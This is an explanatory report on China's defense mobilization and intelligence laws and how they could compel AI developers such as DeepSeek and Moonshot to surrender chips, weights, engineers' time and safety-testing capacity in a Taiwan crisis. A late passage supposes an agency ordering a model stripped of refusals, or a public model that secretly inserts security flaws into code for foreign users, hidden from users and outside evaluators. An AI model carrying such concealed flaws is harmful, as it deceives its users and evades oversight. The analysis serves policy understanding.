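# China's defense mobilization and intelligence laws and their power over AI companies in a crisis

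## Who can give orders to a Chinese AI company

Defense mobilization is the legal process by which China turns civilian economic and social resources into military capacity when it judges that its interests are threatened. China has had a general law on defense mobilization since 2010 and rewrote it in August 2026. It also has intelligence and security laws that bind companies every day. In a crisis over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, who could tell DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, three of China's leading AI developers, what to build, for whom and with which safety checks, and under what law?

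Outside analysts differ in how much attention they give AI when they write about mobilization. In *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, the Institute for the Study of War focuses on the civilian ships that Beijing could take over for an invasion. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, the China analyst Samantha Hoffman gives AI companies much more attention. She concludes that Chinese law treats a model such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, as an asset the state can mobilize. She bases her argument on the text of an April 2026 draft law, not on any case of the state mobilizing a model.

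### The party and the bodies beneath it

The Chinese Communist Party outranks every organ of the state. Xi Jinping leads it as general secretary, together with the few other members of the Politburo Standing Committee. The party's larger Central Committee issues decisions that ministries and legislators carry out. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, passes most laws and decides on mobilization. It is separate from the Politburo Standing Committee, which is far more powerful. The State Council is the central government's cabinet. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the armed forces.

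A legislative session in October 2025 illustrates how these bodies relate. According to Global Times' *China's top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2025), the legislators adopted a revised Maritime Law, amended the Cybersecurity Law, made Zhang Shengmin a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission and removed He Weidong from the same post. Xi, as president, signed the laws. The party had given Zhang the matching post in its own military commission a few days before, so the legislators were ratifying the party's choice.

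The formal process for mobilization is similar. Under Articles 8 and 9 of the 2010 statute, available in English in LexisNexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China*, the Standing Committee decides on nationwide or regional mobilization when the state's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened. The president issues the decree, and the State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly lead the work. Xi is president, chairs the commission and heads the party, so these steps provide less of a check than they would if different people held the offices. The 2026 revision also added the party by name, with Articles 3 and 17 placing the mobilization system under its Central Committee, according to OnlineKhabar, a Nepali news site drawing on Hoffman's analysis.

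An AI company's ordinary dealings are with agencies further down:

- The National Development and Reform Commission is the State Council's planning agency. It steers large investments, including data centres, and handles much of the economic side of mobilization.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, and companies must register public chatbots with it before launch. It doubles as the office of a party commission, which makes it a party organ and a state regulator at once.

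In a crisis, these agencies could make conflicting demands on the same firm. The planners might want DeepSeek's chips for industry while the army wanted them for itself, and the internet regulator might still insist on its content rules. The 2010 law puts the State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly in charge, without ranking one above the other. A serious dispute would presumably go up to the party leadership to decide.

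### Statutes without independent courts

Party decisions tend to precede statutes. China Daily's *Draft revision to China's National Defense Mobilization Law submitted for first reading* (2026) gave implementing the Central Committee's "decisions and arrangements" as one reason for the revision. Sometimes a party department drafts the law itself. *National Defense Education Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page on the legislature-tracking site NPC Observer, names the Central Propaganda Department as principal drafter of that law, which the Standing Committee revised in 2024.

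A company that objected to an order could in theory go to court. Under the constitution, courts judge cases free from "interference by administrative organs, public organizations or individuals", as Macau Daily Times noted, but the constitution also places the party above challenge. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, told judges to avoid the "trap" of judicial independence. Metro US's *China's top judge warns courts on judicial independence* stated that courts ultimately answer to the party leadership. A year later China's State Council published a call by Guo Shengkun, then the party's head of legal affairs, for courts to uphold the party's absolute leadership.

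Reforms that began in 2014 gave Chinese courts some independence from city and county governments by moving court budgets up to the provincial level. In July 2025, China Daily reported, the Central Committee also urged party committees at every level to support courts in judging independently and impartially. But The China Story's *Judicial (In)dependence Under Xi* argues that the 2014 reforms tightened the regime's control of the judiciary. Both claims can be true, because courts can become more independent of a county government without becoming more independent of the party. A developer might well win compensation from a city bureau that took its servers and never paid, but it could not expect a judge to block an order that the national leadership wanted.

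Statutes are useful to the Chinese state even where nobody can enforce them against the leadership. An article in Domino Theory, an online magazine that covers Taiwan and China, describes the legislature as a rubber stamp and the courts as not meaningfully independent, but finds that Beijing often uses national laws to codify and streamline what local governments already do. Its example is the ethnic unity law of 2026, which human rights activists saw as a consolidation of existing repression. Laws for mobilizing civilian resources also coordinate the state's own officials. The same article cites a Beijing defense think tank, Dong Fang Hong, which warned that civilian resources are only potential unless the state can have them "quickly identified, precisely organised and legally allocated". If a general and a mayor make contradictory demands of a data-centre manager, all three need to know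 whose demand counts and who pays.

### Standing duties, activation powers and informal pressure

Standing duties apply in both peace and war, without any prior declaration. The best known comes from the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. If the Ministry of State Security asked Moonshot for one user's chat logs in peacetime, it would rely on a duty of this kind.

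Other powers, known as mobilization powers, apply only after activation. This can happen through a mobilization order, or through an emergency route that lets the authorities take measures without waiting for the legislature, while reporting to it at the same time. Mobilization powers are much stronger, and two of them concern property. Requisition is compulsory temporary use, with return or compensation afterwards. For example, the army might run its own workloads in an Alibaba data centre during a crisis and then hand it back. Expropriation is a compulsory transfer of ownership to the state, with compensation. The state might, for instance, permanently take DeepSeek's chip cluster. The 2010 law provided for requisition, and the 2026 revision added expropriation.

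Officials can also pressure a company informally, without using a legal instrument. They might phone the company, pass a hint through its internal party committee, or take unusually long to grant an approval. Such pressure can be hard to separate from formal power, as Moonshot's route to the stock market shows. Before filing for a listing in Hong Kong, the company dismantled a corporate structure built around an overseas holding company. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* connected the overhaul to Chinese regulators, and China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) described it as a regulatory precondition for the filing. Regulators approve listings under legal authority, but no statute sets out the bargaining power this gives them. In this case, that bargaining power moved a leading AI developer's parent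 company to China, where the other powers described in this section can be applied to it more easily.

The older laws did not anticipate model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model elsewhere, so a ministry with Kimi K3's weights and enough hardware could use the model without Moonshot's help. Requisition suits weights poorly because the state could keep a copy after returning the file, which it cannot do with a building.

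Safety practices are the steps a developer takes to find and limit dangers in its models, such as testing before release, training models to refuse certain requests, monitoring use, reporting incidents and restricting access. For example, Z.AI might delay a new model's release for some weeks while testers try to get it to explain how to build a weapon.

### The developers and their computers

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, which was its only funder until 2026. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reported that Liang put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the first outside round of about 50 billion, which kept him firmly in charge. Observers had expected a state chip fund to lead that round, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI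 rivalry*. State money arrived a few months later, in the second outside round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom in the registration records.

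The new investors together hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a shared vehicle. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the money, which works out to roughly 1.3 percent of the company. Stakes this small give investors information and some influence, but hardly control.

Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin co-founded in early 2023, has backers that include Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and China Mobile. Tencent is also one of DeepSeek's two largest outside investors, so a few big technology groups have ties to several of the smaller developers. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax are independent developers listed in Hong Kong. Alibaba and Tencent are much larger listed companies with many businesses besides AI. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, is private.

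A company's ownership would not shield it from mobilization. Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs the Taiwanese firm Secure Taiwan Associate Corporation, told Radio Taiwan International that the revised law lets the authorities take the assets of any company operating in China, whether state-owned, private or foreign-invested. He called it "a blank check". Yang is not a neutral observer, but on this point his reading matches Hoffman's view that the obligations fall on AI developers as a class.

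Ownership of the computers is more complicated. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps over 1,000 Chinese data-centre sites with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the Chinese total and rents nearly all of it. State-owned telecom carriers own a third, so a good part of the industry already rents from the state. Alibaba also rents computing power to others. It held 32.8 percent of China's cloud infrastructure market in 2025, according to Gartner figures published by China Innovation Watch, so an order to Alibaba would affect many other firms.

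China has plenty of data center buildings but too few good chips to put in them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in the world's leading AI chips. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026) cautions that the "China" category does not mean that the government owns the chips.

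*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate that capacity rented overseas makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026, with two thirds of the overseas demand going to Southeast Asia. In Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a report on the growing risks of using Southeast Asian computing power, people in the data-centre business say that companies commonly compromise by training their models abroad, where the best Nvidia chips are, and running the finished models at home. Chinese officials cannot requisition a data centre in Malaysia, but they can give orders to the Chinese company that rents it, which can use the machines only as long as the landlord keeps them switched on. US rules from November 2026 already require a data centre anywhere in the world to hold a licence before it serves Chinese firms on advanced chips.

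Many of these developers publish their models' weights, the parameters a model learns in training. Users can download and customise Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (ChinaTechNews, *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, 2026). The army therefore needs no legal power to obtain K3, since it can download the model like anyone else and retrain it to drop its refusals. Orders matter for what a company has not given away, above all its unreleased models, its engineers' time and its chips.

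### Time and computing power for safety checks

Safety work uses those same engineers and chips. To test a model for dangerous abilities, developers run it many thousands of times and have skilled people read the results, which delays its release. Monitoring a model in use takes computing power for as long as the service runs. There are no public figures on what this work costs a Chinese developer, so outsiders can't say how much a company would save by skipping it.

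Computing power was scarce in late 2026 even without a war. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, described Z.AI as behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot had warned that losing overseas capacity could stretch the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Domestic chips cannot quickly make up the shortfall. Garcia Herrero puts two leading ones, from Huawei and Cambricon, at 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and Chinese factories cannot make enough of them. A Taiwan crisis would probably cut off much of the capacity rented abroad just as the armed forces began asking for a share of what was left at home. A developer would then have to free up computing time, and a month of testing before release is one of the few large blocks it could give up without making the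 model less capable.

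## The first mobilization law and the older emergency powers, 1994 to 2010

For its first six decades, the People's Republic had no general law on mobilizing civilians for war, though it mobilized them repeatedly. During the Korean War it ran the north-east as a single mobilization region, and in the 1960s it added offices for arms production and military transport as it prepared for fighting on several borders. *Some Thoughts on China's National Defense Mobilization* (Ouyang 2016) describes the older arrangements as decentralized and too concerned with raising troops. Ouyang Wei was a senior colonel teaching at the army's National Defense University.

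In November 1994 the government set up mobilization committees at every level to bring military officers and civilian officials together. According to the government white paper *China's National Defense in 2010* (Xinhua, 2011), leaders of the State Council and the Central Military Commission headed the national committee. By then the national committee had five offices, for the armed forces, the economy, civil air defense, transport and defense education.

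Two statutes followed, the Martial Law of March 1996 and the National Defense Law, which China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defence* (2009) dates to 14 March 1997. The Martial Law deals with unrest at home. The National Defense Law lets the state mobilize the country against threats and call on civilian resources, but it contains little on procedure. *National mobilization law gets review* (Zhu, 2009) reports that Luo Haixi, a researcher at the National Defense University, argued that a separate mobilization law would standardize the procedures and give them more legal backing.

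### Twelve years on the agenda

The Standing Committee put a mobilization law on its agenda in 1998. Drafting began in September 2000, according to Xinhua's *China passes National Defense Mobilization Law to safeguard security* (2010). The State Council approved a draft in December 2008, according to Lee and Kim's *China's National Defense Mobilization Law* (2023). Legislators first discussed the bill on 20 April 2009, returned to it that December and passed it on 26 February 2010, with one vote against and one abstention. It took effect on 1 July.

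Accounts of the delay conflict. Pan Zheng, another National Defense University researcher, told Zhu that the army had pushed for the law for years and that constant military and government reforms had delayed it. Defense News' *In China, State Bid for Military Control Goes Down, for Now* (2009) reported instead that the government was trying to loosen the party's hold on the army, and that party and army leaders opposed the bill. Pan's version is easier to believe. The clause that supposedly threatened the party's hold, under which the legislature decides on mobilization and the president issues the order, repeated powers that the constitution had granted since 1982. The defense minister, a member of the Central Military Commission, argued for the bill before the legislature, which passed it ten months later with that clause intact.

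Local governments had long supplied army units with food, fuel and cash for exercises. As exercises became more frequent, the bills grew, and Beijing did not always pay them. Mulvenon, in *2010 National People's Congress Highlights*, reads the law partly as a settlement of this dispute, in which Beijing wrote down its demands and gave localities a way to seek redress. Cheng (2010), in *Is There Still a Need for War Time Mobilization?*, adds a commercial motive. Commandeering assets had worked tolerably in a planned economy, but foreign investors would leave if they thought officials could seize their assets at will, so the law set out roughly what they were liable for.

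The drafters also argued about what "mobilization" meant. SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test* reports that Sun Zhenping, an official in the legislature's legal affairs commission, mentioned the debate at a press conference on the day the law passed, but it does not give the rival definitions. Sun's other remarks suggest that one likely point of dispute was whether the word covers only war or civil emergencies too. Chinascope's *National Defense Mobilization Implementation Act and Emergency Response Act Interrelated* quotes him saying that the law took account of both "responding to war" and "responding to emergencies". Ouyang's definition also includes both.

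The 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law never defines mobilization, though it defines military goods in Article 37, national defense service in Article 48 and civilian resources in Article 54. Article 3 ties the mobilization system to the emergency-response system, but Article 8 allows a mobilization order only when sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. An earthquake would not normally meet that test, but a cyberattack on the power grid might. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would decide.

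### How the 2010 law worked

Ordinarily, the State Council and the Central Military Commission first propose mobilization under Article 9. Under Article 8, the Standing Committee then decides whether to mobilize, and the president issues the order.

Article 9 also lets the same two bodies take "necessary" emergency measures if a threat is direct and needs an immediate response. They have to report to the Standing Committee as they act, but the article sets no deadline for a vote and has no rule for what happens if the legislators object. The two bodies could probably requisition property this way before the Standing Committee decides, because Article 9 covers every measure in the law. However, several later articles, including those on requisition, apply only once "the state decides" to mobilize, which could mean that the two bodies have to wait for the Standing Committee before using them.

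Some duties applied in peacetime. Article 19 provided for the potential survey, the official count of civilian resources the state could mobilize. Article 39 required companies with an assigned role in military production to keep equipment, materials, technology and trained staff ready for that work.

Articles 54 to 58 of the law set the rules on requisition, according to the Chinese text on the Chaozhou city government's website. After activation, governments at county level and above could requisition civilian resources if reserves could not meet the need in time. The definition covered facilities, equipment, sites and other materials that an organization or person "owns or uses", so renting would not have protected a company such as ByteDance, which rents nearly all its data-centre capacity.

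Article 55 required an army unit that wanted the machines to submit a request to the local government, which would organize the requisition, register the property and give the holder a receipt. If the army needed the property altered, the state paid for the work under Article 57. Under Article 58, the local government had to return the property promptly after use, restored to its original function, and pay compensation for anything lost or beyond repair and for "direct economic losses". That phrase would probably exclude an AI developer's largest loss, the business it lost while it was without its servers.

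Article 56 exempted homes and household necessities, along with what nurseries, orphanages, care homes and similar institutions needed for the people in their care. Other laws and regulations could add exemptions. The article did not protect a company's research or the equipment it used to keep a product safe.

The law could mobilize people too. Under Article 49, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owed national defense service, which meant supporting military operations, relieving war damage and helping to keep public order. Specialists with rare technical skills could be called on at any age. Article 51 extended the duty to listed kinds of organizations, including telecom companies, news media, power suppliers and defense research institutes. The list did not obviously cover independent AI laboratories, but their engineers would have owed service as citizens. Article 53 required their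 employers to keep paying them while they served.

Articles 63 to 66 dealt with special measures. The State Council and the Central Military Commission could impose controls on:

- finance, commerce and trade
- transport, post and telecommunications
- publishing, broadcasting, film and television
- information networks
- energy and water supply
- medicine, food and grain

They could also restrict the movement of people and goods, and put companies on special working arrangements. The list of industries ended with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on", and the article also allowed any necessary "other special measures". The law did not define "control", so it could mean anything from reporting requirements to officials running a company's operations. Article 65 limited the measures to a set area and period, and Article 66 required the authorities to end them once the need had passed.

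The 2009 draft capped fines at 20,000 yuan for individuals and 200,000 yuan, then about $29,000, for companies, but the final law set no amounts. Under Article 69, a company that refused requisition or deliberately delayed a military order would get a deadline to comply. If it missed the deadline, the authorities could force it to comply and fine it. Article 70 provided for disciplining officials who withheld receipts, failed to return property or abused their powers. Article 71 allowed for the prosecution of companies or officials in serious cases.

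Mulvenon thought the return-and-compensation rule gave owners a basis to sue. But they might have had to wait, because Article 67 provided for suspending lawsuits and time limits if a mobilization order kept the courts from working normally.

### Martial law, mobilization and a state of war

China has separate legal powers for disorder, for threats to the state and for war. The table shows the main differences, based on the 2010 mobilization law and the current National Defense Law.

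| | Martial law | Defense mobilization | State of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Riots or serious unrest that ordinary measures cannot contain (Martial Law, Article 2) | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security (mobilization law, Article 8) | An armed attack on China, or a treaty duty of common defense (constitution, Article 67) |
| Who decides | The Standing Committee for the country or a whole province; the State Council for part of a province | The Standing Committee, or the State Council and Central Military Commission by the emergency route | The Standing Committee, when the full legislature is not in session |
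| Who announces it | The president, or the premier for part of a province | The president | The president |
| Powers over companies | Control of the press and telecoms; temporary requisition (Articles 13 and 17) | Requisition, national defense service, military production, special measures | General power to pool people, materials and money (National Defense Law, Article 52) |

Under Article 8 of CECC's *Martial Law of the People's Republic of China* (1996), police and armed police enforce martial law, and the army joins in only if the State Council asks and the Central Military Commission agrees. Martial law protects property less than mobilization does in one respect, because in an extreme emergency Article 17 lets the commander on the spot requisition buildings, vehicles and equipment without first going through the local government. Even without a declaration of martial law, Article 31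 lets a province seal off an area of sudden disorder with the State Council's approval. A 2004 amendment, included in USC US-China Institute's *Constitution of the People's Republic of China, 1982* (1982), replaced "martial law" in the constitution with "state of emergency", but the 1996 statute kept its name.

The grounds for a state of war in China Justice Observer's *Constitution of China (2018)* (2018) fit a Taiwan crisis badly. If Beijing attacked first, it would have to present the island's resistance, or American intervention, as an armed attack on China. Mobilization needs only a threat to "unity", and Beijing already describes Taiwanese independence as one. Mobilization is therefore the power an AI company would most likely face over Taiwan, quite possibly before any shooting began. The authorities could also impose martial law where they feared unrest. Ouyang lists local martial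 law and curfews among the measures a mobilized state might take.

### The 2020 revision of the National Defense Law

The Standing Committee revised the National Defense Law in December 2020, effective 1 January 2021. Article 47, as given in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), added threats to China's "development interests" to the grounds for mobilization. The mobilization law kept its four older grounds until its 2026 revision. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) treats the wider grounds as the key change in that revision, but they had already been in the National Defense Law for more than five years.

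The law does not define "development interests". Territory and security are already elastic terms, but this one extends to economics. A foreign embargo on advanced chips, for example, could threaten China's development without threatening its borders. For those five years, the two statutes differed on whether such a threat could justify mobilization. The difference would hardly have stopped the leadership, because the Standing Committee both interprets laws and decides on mobilization, and the constitution lists no grounds for mobilization.

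The revision also kept the power of expropriation that an August 2009 amendment had added to the law. Article 51 lets the state "expropriate or requisition" equipment, premises and "other properties" for mobilization, with "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct losses. The state therefore had this power before the 2010 mobilization law, which did not include expropriation until it was revised in 2026. Article 30 in China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense* names cyberspace among the domains in which the state protects its activities and assets.

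### Sixteen years without a declared mobilization

There is no public record of the Standing Committee deciding on mobilization under the 2010 law or of a president ordering it. This is good evidence that nationwide mobilization never happened, since reservists across the country would have had to report for duty. It is weaker evidence that the emergency route was never used. Article 9 required a report to the Standing Committee but not a public announcement, so a small, local use could have gone unnoticed.

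Chinese officials often use the word "mobilize" for deployments that do not require a presidential order. Ouyang counts more than 4.2 million militia members, reservists and traffic police whom several provinces called out during the snowstorms of early 2008, and over 62,000 militia members and reservists sent to the Sichuan earthquake that May. The 2010 white paper describes the militia mobilizing more than 90,000 people a year to guard bridges, tunnels and railways. These deployments show that the committees could quickly move large numbers of people for tasks such as clearing ice from power lines, but they are little guide to how the state would handle a software company that did not want to hand over its servers. The rules on requisition and compensation that apply after activation have never, as far as is known, been tested on a company of any kind.

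### Data, software and new technology

The 2010 law does not mention data, software or emerging technology. Its drafters were thinking of trucks, ships, warehouses and factories. The closest provisions are Article 39, which requires military suppliers to hold reserves of technology, Article 40, which provides official support for "dual-use" technology (useful to both soldiers and civilians), and Article 63, which refers to information networks.

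Cheng noted in 2010 that Chinese military writers wanted to use university and company laboratories for wartime research, and thought this deserved more attention than requisitioning ships and aircraft. Ouyang called for a mobilization database and an online platform connecting military and civilian networks.

The old text would have reached some of an AI developer's assets much more easily than others. Servers are equipment and a data centre is a facility, so Article 54 covered both. Engineers had a duty to serve, and the authorities could have controlled an online chatbot as part of an information network. Model weights are harder to classify, because the article's catch-all term, *wuzi*, ordinarily means physical goods and supplies, and a lawyer could have argued that a file of numbers was neither. The term "other properties" in the 2020 National Defense Law fits weights better, but that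 law left the detailed procedure to other statutes. The mobilization law kept its 2010 wording until the 82-article revision described in China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) took effect on 1 October 2026.

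## The security and intelligence laws of 2014 to 2023 and the dispute over refusal

Between 2014 and 2021, China's legislature passed five laws that oblige companies to help the security services even without a mobilization order. Most foreign debate about these laws concerns Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which imposes a duty to cooperate. Lawyers and governments have disagreed since 2017 about whether a company could refuse. They mostly had the telecom equipment maker Huawei in mind, but the same articles bind the AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

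### Five laws and the price of refusing

The table lists the articles that matter most to a company. "State security" means the Ministry of State Security and its local offices. The Cybersecurity Law's article numbers and fines come from the 2016 text.

| Law | Help that a company owes | Who can ask | Secrecy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterespionage Law (2014, revised 2023) | Support and assistance (Article 8); documents and data (26); help from internet service providers in espionage cases (41) | State security | Keep counter-espionage secrets (8) | Warning or public criticism (58); Data Security Law fines for withholding data (59); up to 10 days' detention and 30,000 yuan for obstruction (60) |
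| National Security Law (2015) | Necessary support (77); cooperation with security measures (79) | State security, police, military bodies | Keep state secrets (77) | Liability under other laws (13) |
| Cybersecurity Law (2016, amended 2025) | Technical support (28) | Police, state security | None in Article 28 | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in serious or repeated cases (69) |
| National Intelligence Law (2017, amended 2018) | Support, assistance and cooperation (7, 14) | Intelligence arms of state security and the police; military intelligence | Keep intelligence secrets (7) | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction (28) or leaks (29) |
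| Data Security Law (2021) | Cooperation when agencies obtain data (35) | Police, state security | None in Article 35 | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (48) |

The fines are trivial for a large company. At the exchange rate given in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, 500,000 yuan is about $74,000. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised 100,000 times as much. Individuals have more to fear, because obstruction can lead to detention and, in serious cases, prosecution. Article 33 of the Counterespionage Law also lets the Ministry of State Security stop a citizen from leaving the country if it thinks they might harm national security while abroad.

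The Counterespionage Law has the most detailed procedures (English text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Under Article 25, officers can inspect a company's electronic equipment and programs with approval from the head of a city-level state security office. If they find a danger to national security, they order the company to correct it, and they can seal or seize the equipment if the danger remains. Article 26 lets them obtain documents and data with the same level of approval, within the limits of their assignment.

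The law also limits what officers can do. At least two must attend, with identification and paperwork, and they must record important searches and seizures on video. Article 11 allows them to use what they collect only for counter-espionage work and requires them to protect trade secrets. But most of the people who enforce these rules work for the same ministry as the officers.

Counter-espionage is also a broad category. The 2023 definition of espionage includes stealing or illegally providing any "document, data, material or article related to national security or interests" for foreign organizations. According to China Daily, Article 70 applies the law's relevant provisions to acts other than espionage that endanger national security. A state security office that wanted a developer's data could usually describe its purpose in those terms.

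The National Security Law is more general. In evidence to the German parliament, Frank Pieke called it the "umbrella" over the counter-espionage, intelligence and cybersecurity laws. In DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), Article 77 requires citizens and organizations to give state security, the police and military bodies the support they need. Article 81 provides for compensation for property lost while helping, and Article 82 gives a right to complain about officials. Once the state decides on mobilization, Article 65 allows the agencies managing the crisis to restrict organizations' rights and add to their duties, as other laws or the Standing Committee provide. When several measures would work, Article 66 requires the agencies to choose the one that best protects those rights.

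Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, including companies that run online services, to give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security when they protect national security or investigate crimes. Jamestown Foundation (2024) cites it to argue that ByteDance is expected under Chinese law to support the state's operations. Murray Scot Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, warned that the intelligence law would burden companies much more when combined with the Cybersecurity Law, which gives officials more specific access to corporate networks, including proprietary code.

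The 2020 draft of the Data Security Law required police and state security to go through "strict approval procedures" before obtaining data. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* suggested that this could be a step toward limiting the intelligence law. The final version kept the requirement as Article 35, but the approval comes from inside the state, and the article does not mention military intelligence.

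### The text of the National Intelligence Law

China's legislature passed the intelligence law in June 2017 and amended it in April 2018, keeping the total at 32 articles, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China* (2018). The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by its intelligence service, describes the law as China's first official authorization of intelligence work. The law does not name the agencies, but Article 5 describes them as the intelligence arms of state security and the police, plus military intelligence, which Article 3 puts under the Central Military Commission. A developer could therefore get requests from three services under two chains of command.

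Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) imposes a duty to cooperate "in accordance with the law". That phrase might limit the help, so that a company owes only the kinds of assistance that another provision specifies. On a harsher reading, it limits the intelligence work, and a company owes whatever an agency asks for through its own proper procedures. A company would struggle to check even whether the agency had followed those procedures, since several articles leave them to "relevant state regulations" that the law does not list. Tanner expected that officials might keep the implementing rules secret.

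Several articles protect the people and companies subject to intelligence work. The work must respect human rights and lawful interests (Article 8). Officers may not exceed their powers or leak trade secrets (Article 19), and they face punishment if they do (Article 31). Anyone can report an abuse, and the body that accepts the complaint must investigate it and report back (Article 27). But Tanner found no procedure for suing over an improper demand or suspending it during a review, so the agency would already have a company's files by the time the company's complaint was examined.

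Three later articles of the law turn the general duty into specific powers. Article 14 lets the agencies require "necessary" support from organizations and citizens. Under Article 16, officers with the right approval and identification can enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or take files, materials and articles. Under Article 17, they can get priority use of vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, or requisition them. They can also install their own equipment on the site, but afterwards they must restore the property, pay the costs and compensate for losses.

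Requisition is therefore also possible in peacetime, though for fewer kinds of property than under the mobilization law. An intelligence service could take over a room in an Alibaba data centre and install its own machines there without an order from the Standing Committee. Article 17 does not mention computers. An agency might classify servers as communications equipment, but that would be hard to justify for 10,000 AI chips, and the mobilization law fits a large seizure of computing power much better.

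Article 28 of the intelligence law punishes people who obstruct intelligence work, but the law does not define obstruction or, as Tanner pointed out, distinguish active interference from failing to help. A counter-espionage rule quoted in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* treats a refusal to give legally required help as intentional obstruction. The intelligence law has no equivalent provision, but the rule suggests how an officer would likely read Article 28 if an engineer refused to help.

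### Requests that an agency could make of an AI developer

The laws apply most clearly to user conversations, which are plainly data. Article 35 of the Data Security Law and Article 26 of the Counterespionage Law both require companies to cooperate when the agencies follow the rules for obtaining data. *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019), a Financial Times article, quotes the Beijing lawyer Wang Congwei as saying that Huawei "cannot refuse". Other lawyers agreed that refusing would be especially hard for data stored in China. Developers commonly train models abroad but run them in China, so foreign users' conversations often end up on Chinese servers too. Neither Article 35 nor Article 26 exempts foreigners' data.

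Applying these laws to model weights takes more argument, though less than applying the old mobilization law. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which seems to include weights. Article 16 of the intelligence law, which refers to "files, materials and articles", probably covers them too. An agency would need the power to obtain weights only for unreleased models.

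A developer would have trouble getting compensation if an agency copied its model weights. The intelligence law provides compensation for property losses, but the company would still have its own copy of the weights. It would have to show that it had lost something, perhaps because a state-backed rival later had a very similar model. The duty to return requisitioned property covers vehicles, equipment and buildings, and no article sets a date for deleting a copied file.

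An agency that needed engineers' time would turn to Article 14. It could ask for as many engineers as were "necessary", for as long as necessary, with no other limit. The law does not provide for their wages, whereas the 2010 mobilization law required employers to keep paying people called up for service. Article 12 offers a friendlier route by letting agencies form cooperative relationships with organizations and entrust work to them. Such an arrangement would often look like an ordinary contract, and a developer short of money or chips might welcome one.

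Requests to modify a model are the most difficult case. Suppose an intelligence service wanted a version of an unreleased Moonshot model that never refuses a request, for sorting through intercepted email. No article mentions retraining a model, but such work looks like technical support, and the service would use the result itself. Now suppose the service wanted the public version to insert security flaws into code written for certain foreign customers. The developer would be deceiving its own users. The laws do not mention that kind of request either, and the Huawei dispute was about whether the general duty to assist could include it.

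State security has one explicit power to demand changes to software, in Article 25 of the Counterespionage Law. It applies when officers find a danger to national security during an inspection, so they could use it to make a chatbot stop answering questions about missile bases. Using it to remove refusals would require a strained argument that the refusals themselves were a danger.

A developer that altered a model for an agency could not tell its users or the outside researchers who test its models, and perhaps only a few of its own safety staff would know. A published safety evaluation would still describe the public model accurately but omit a private variant with no safeguards. Outsiders could find evidence only of the second kind of request, for hidden flaws in the public version.

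### Defense and offense

Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese law enforcement, wrote within weeks of the law's passage that it shifted citizens' and companies' obligations from intelligence "defense" to "offense". Under the Counterespionage Law they mainly had to guard against foreign spies, but the new law obliged them to help China's own agencies gather information. It did not define "intelligence", and it adopted Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" idea of national security, which Tanner thought could bring almost any economic or technological matter within intelligence work.

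The change was smaller than Tanner's title suggests. He noted that earlier laws already let officers enter premises, read files and requisition equipment. Since 2015, the National Security Law had also required support for security and military bodies, without limiting that support to defensive work. The 2017 law added an explicit link between that duty and intelligence gathering, at home and abroad.

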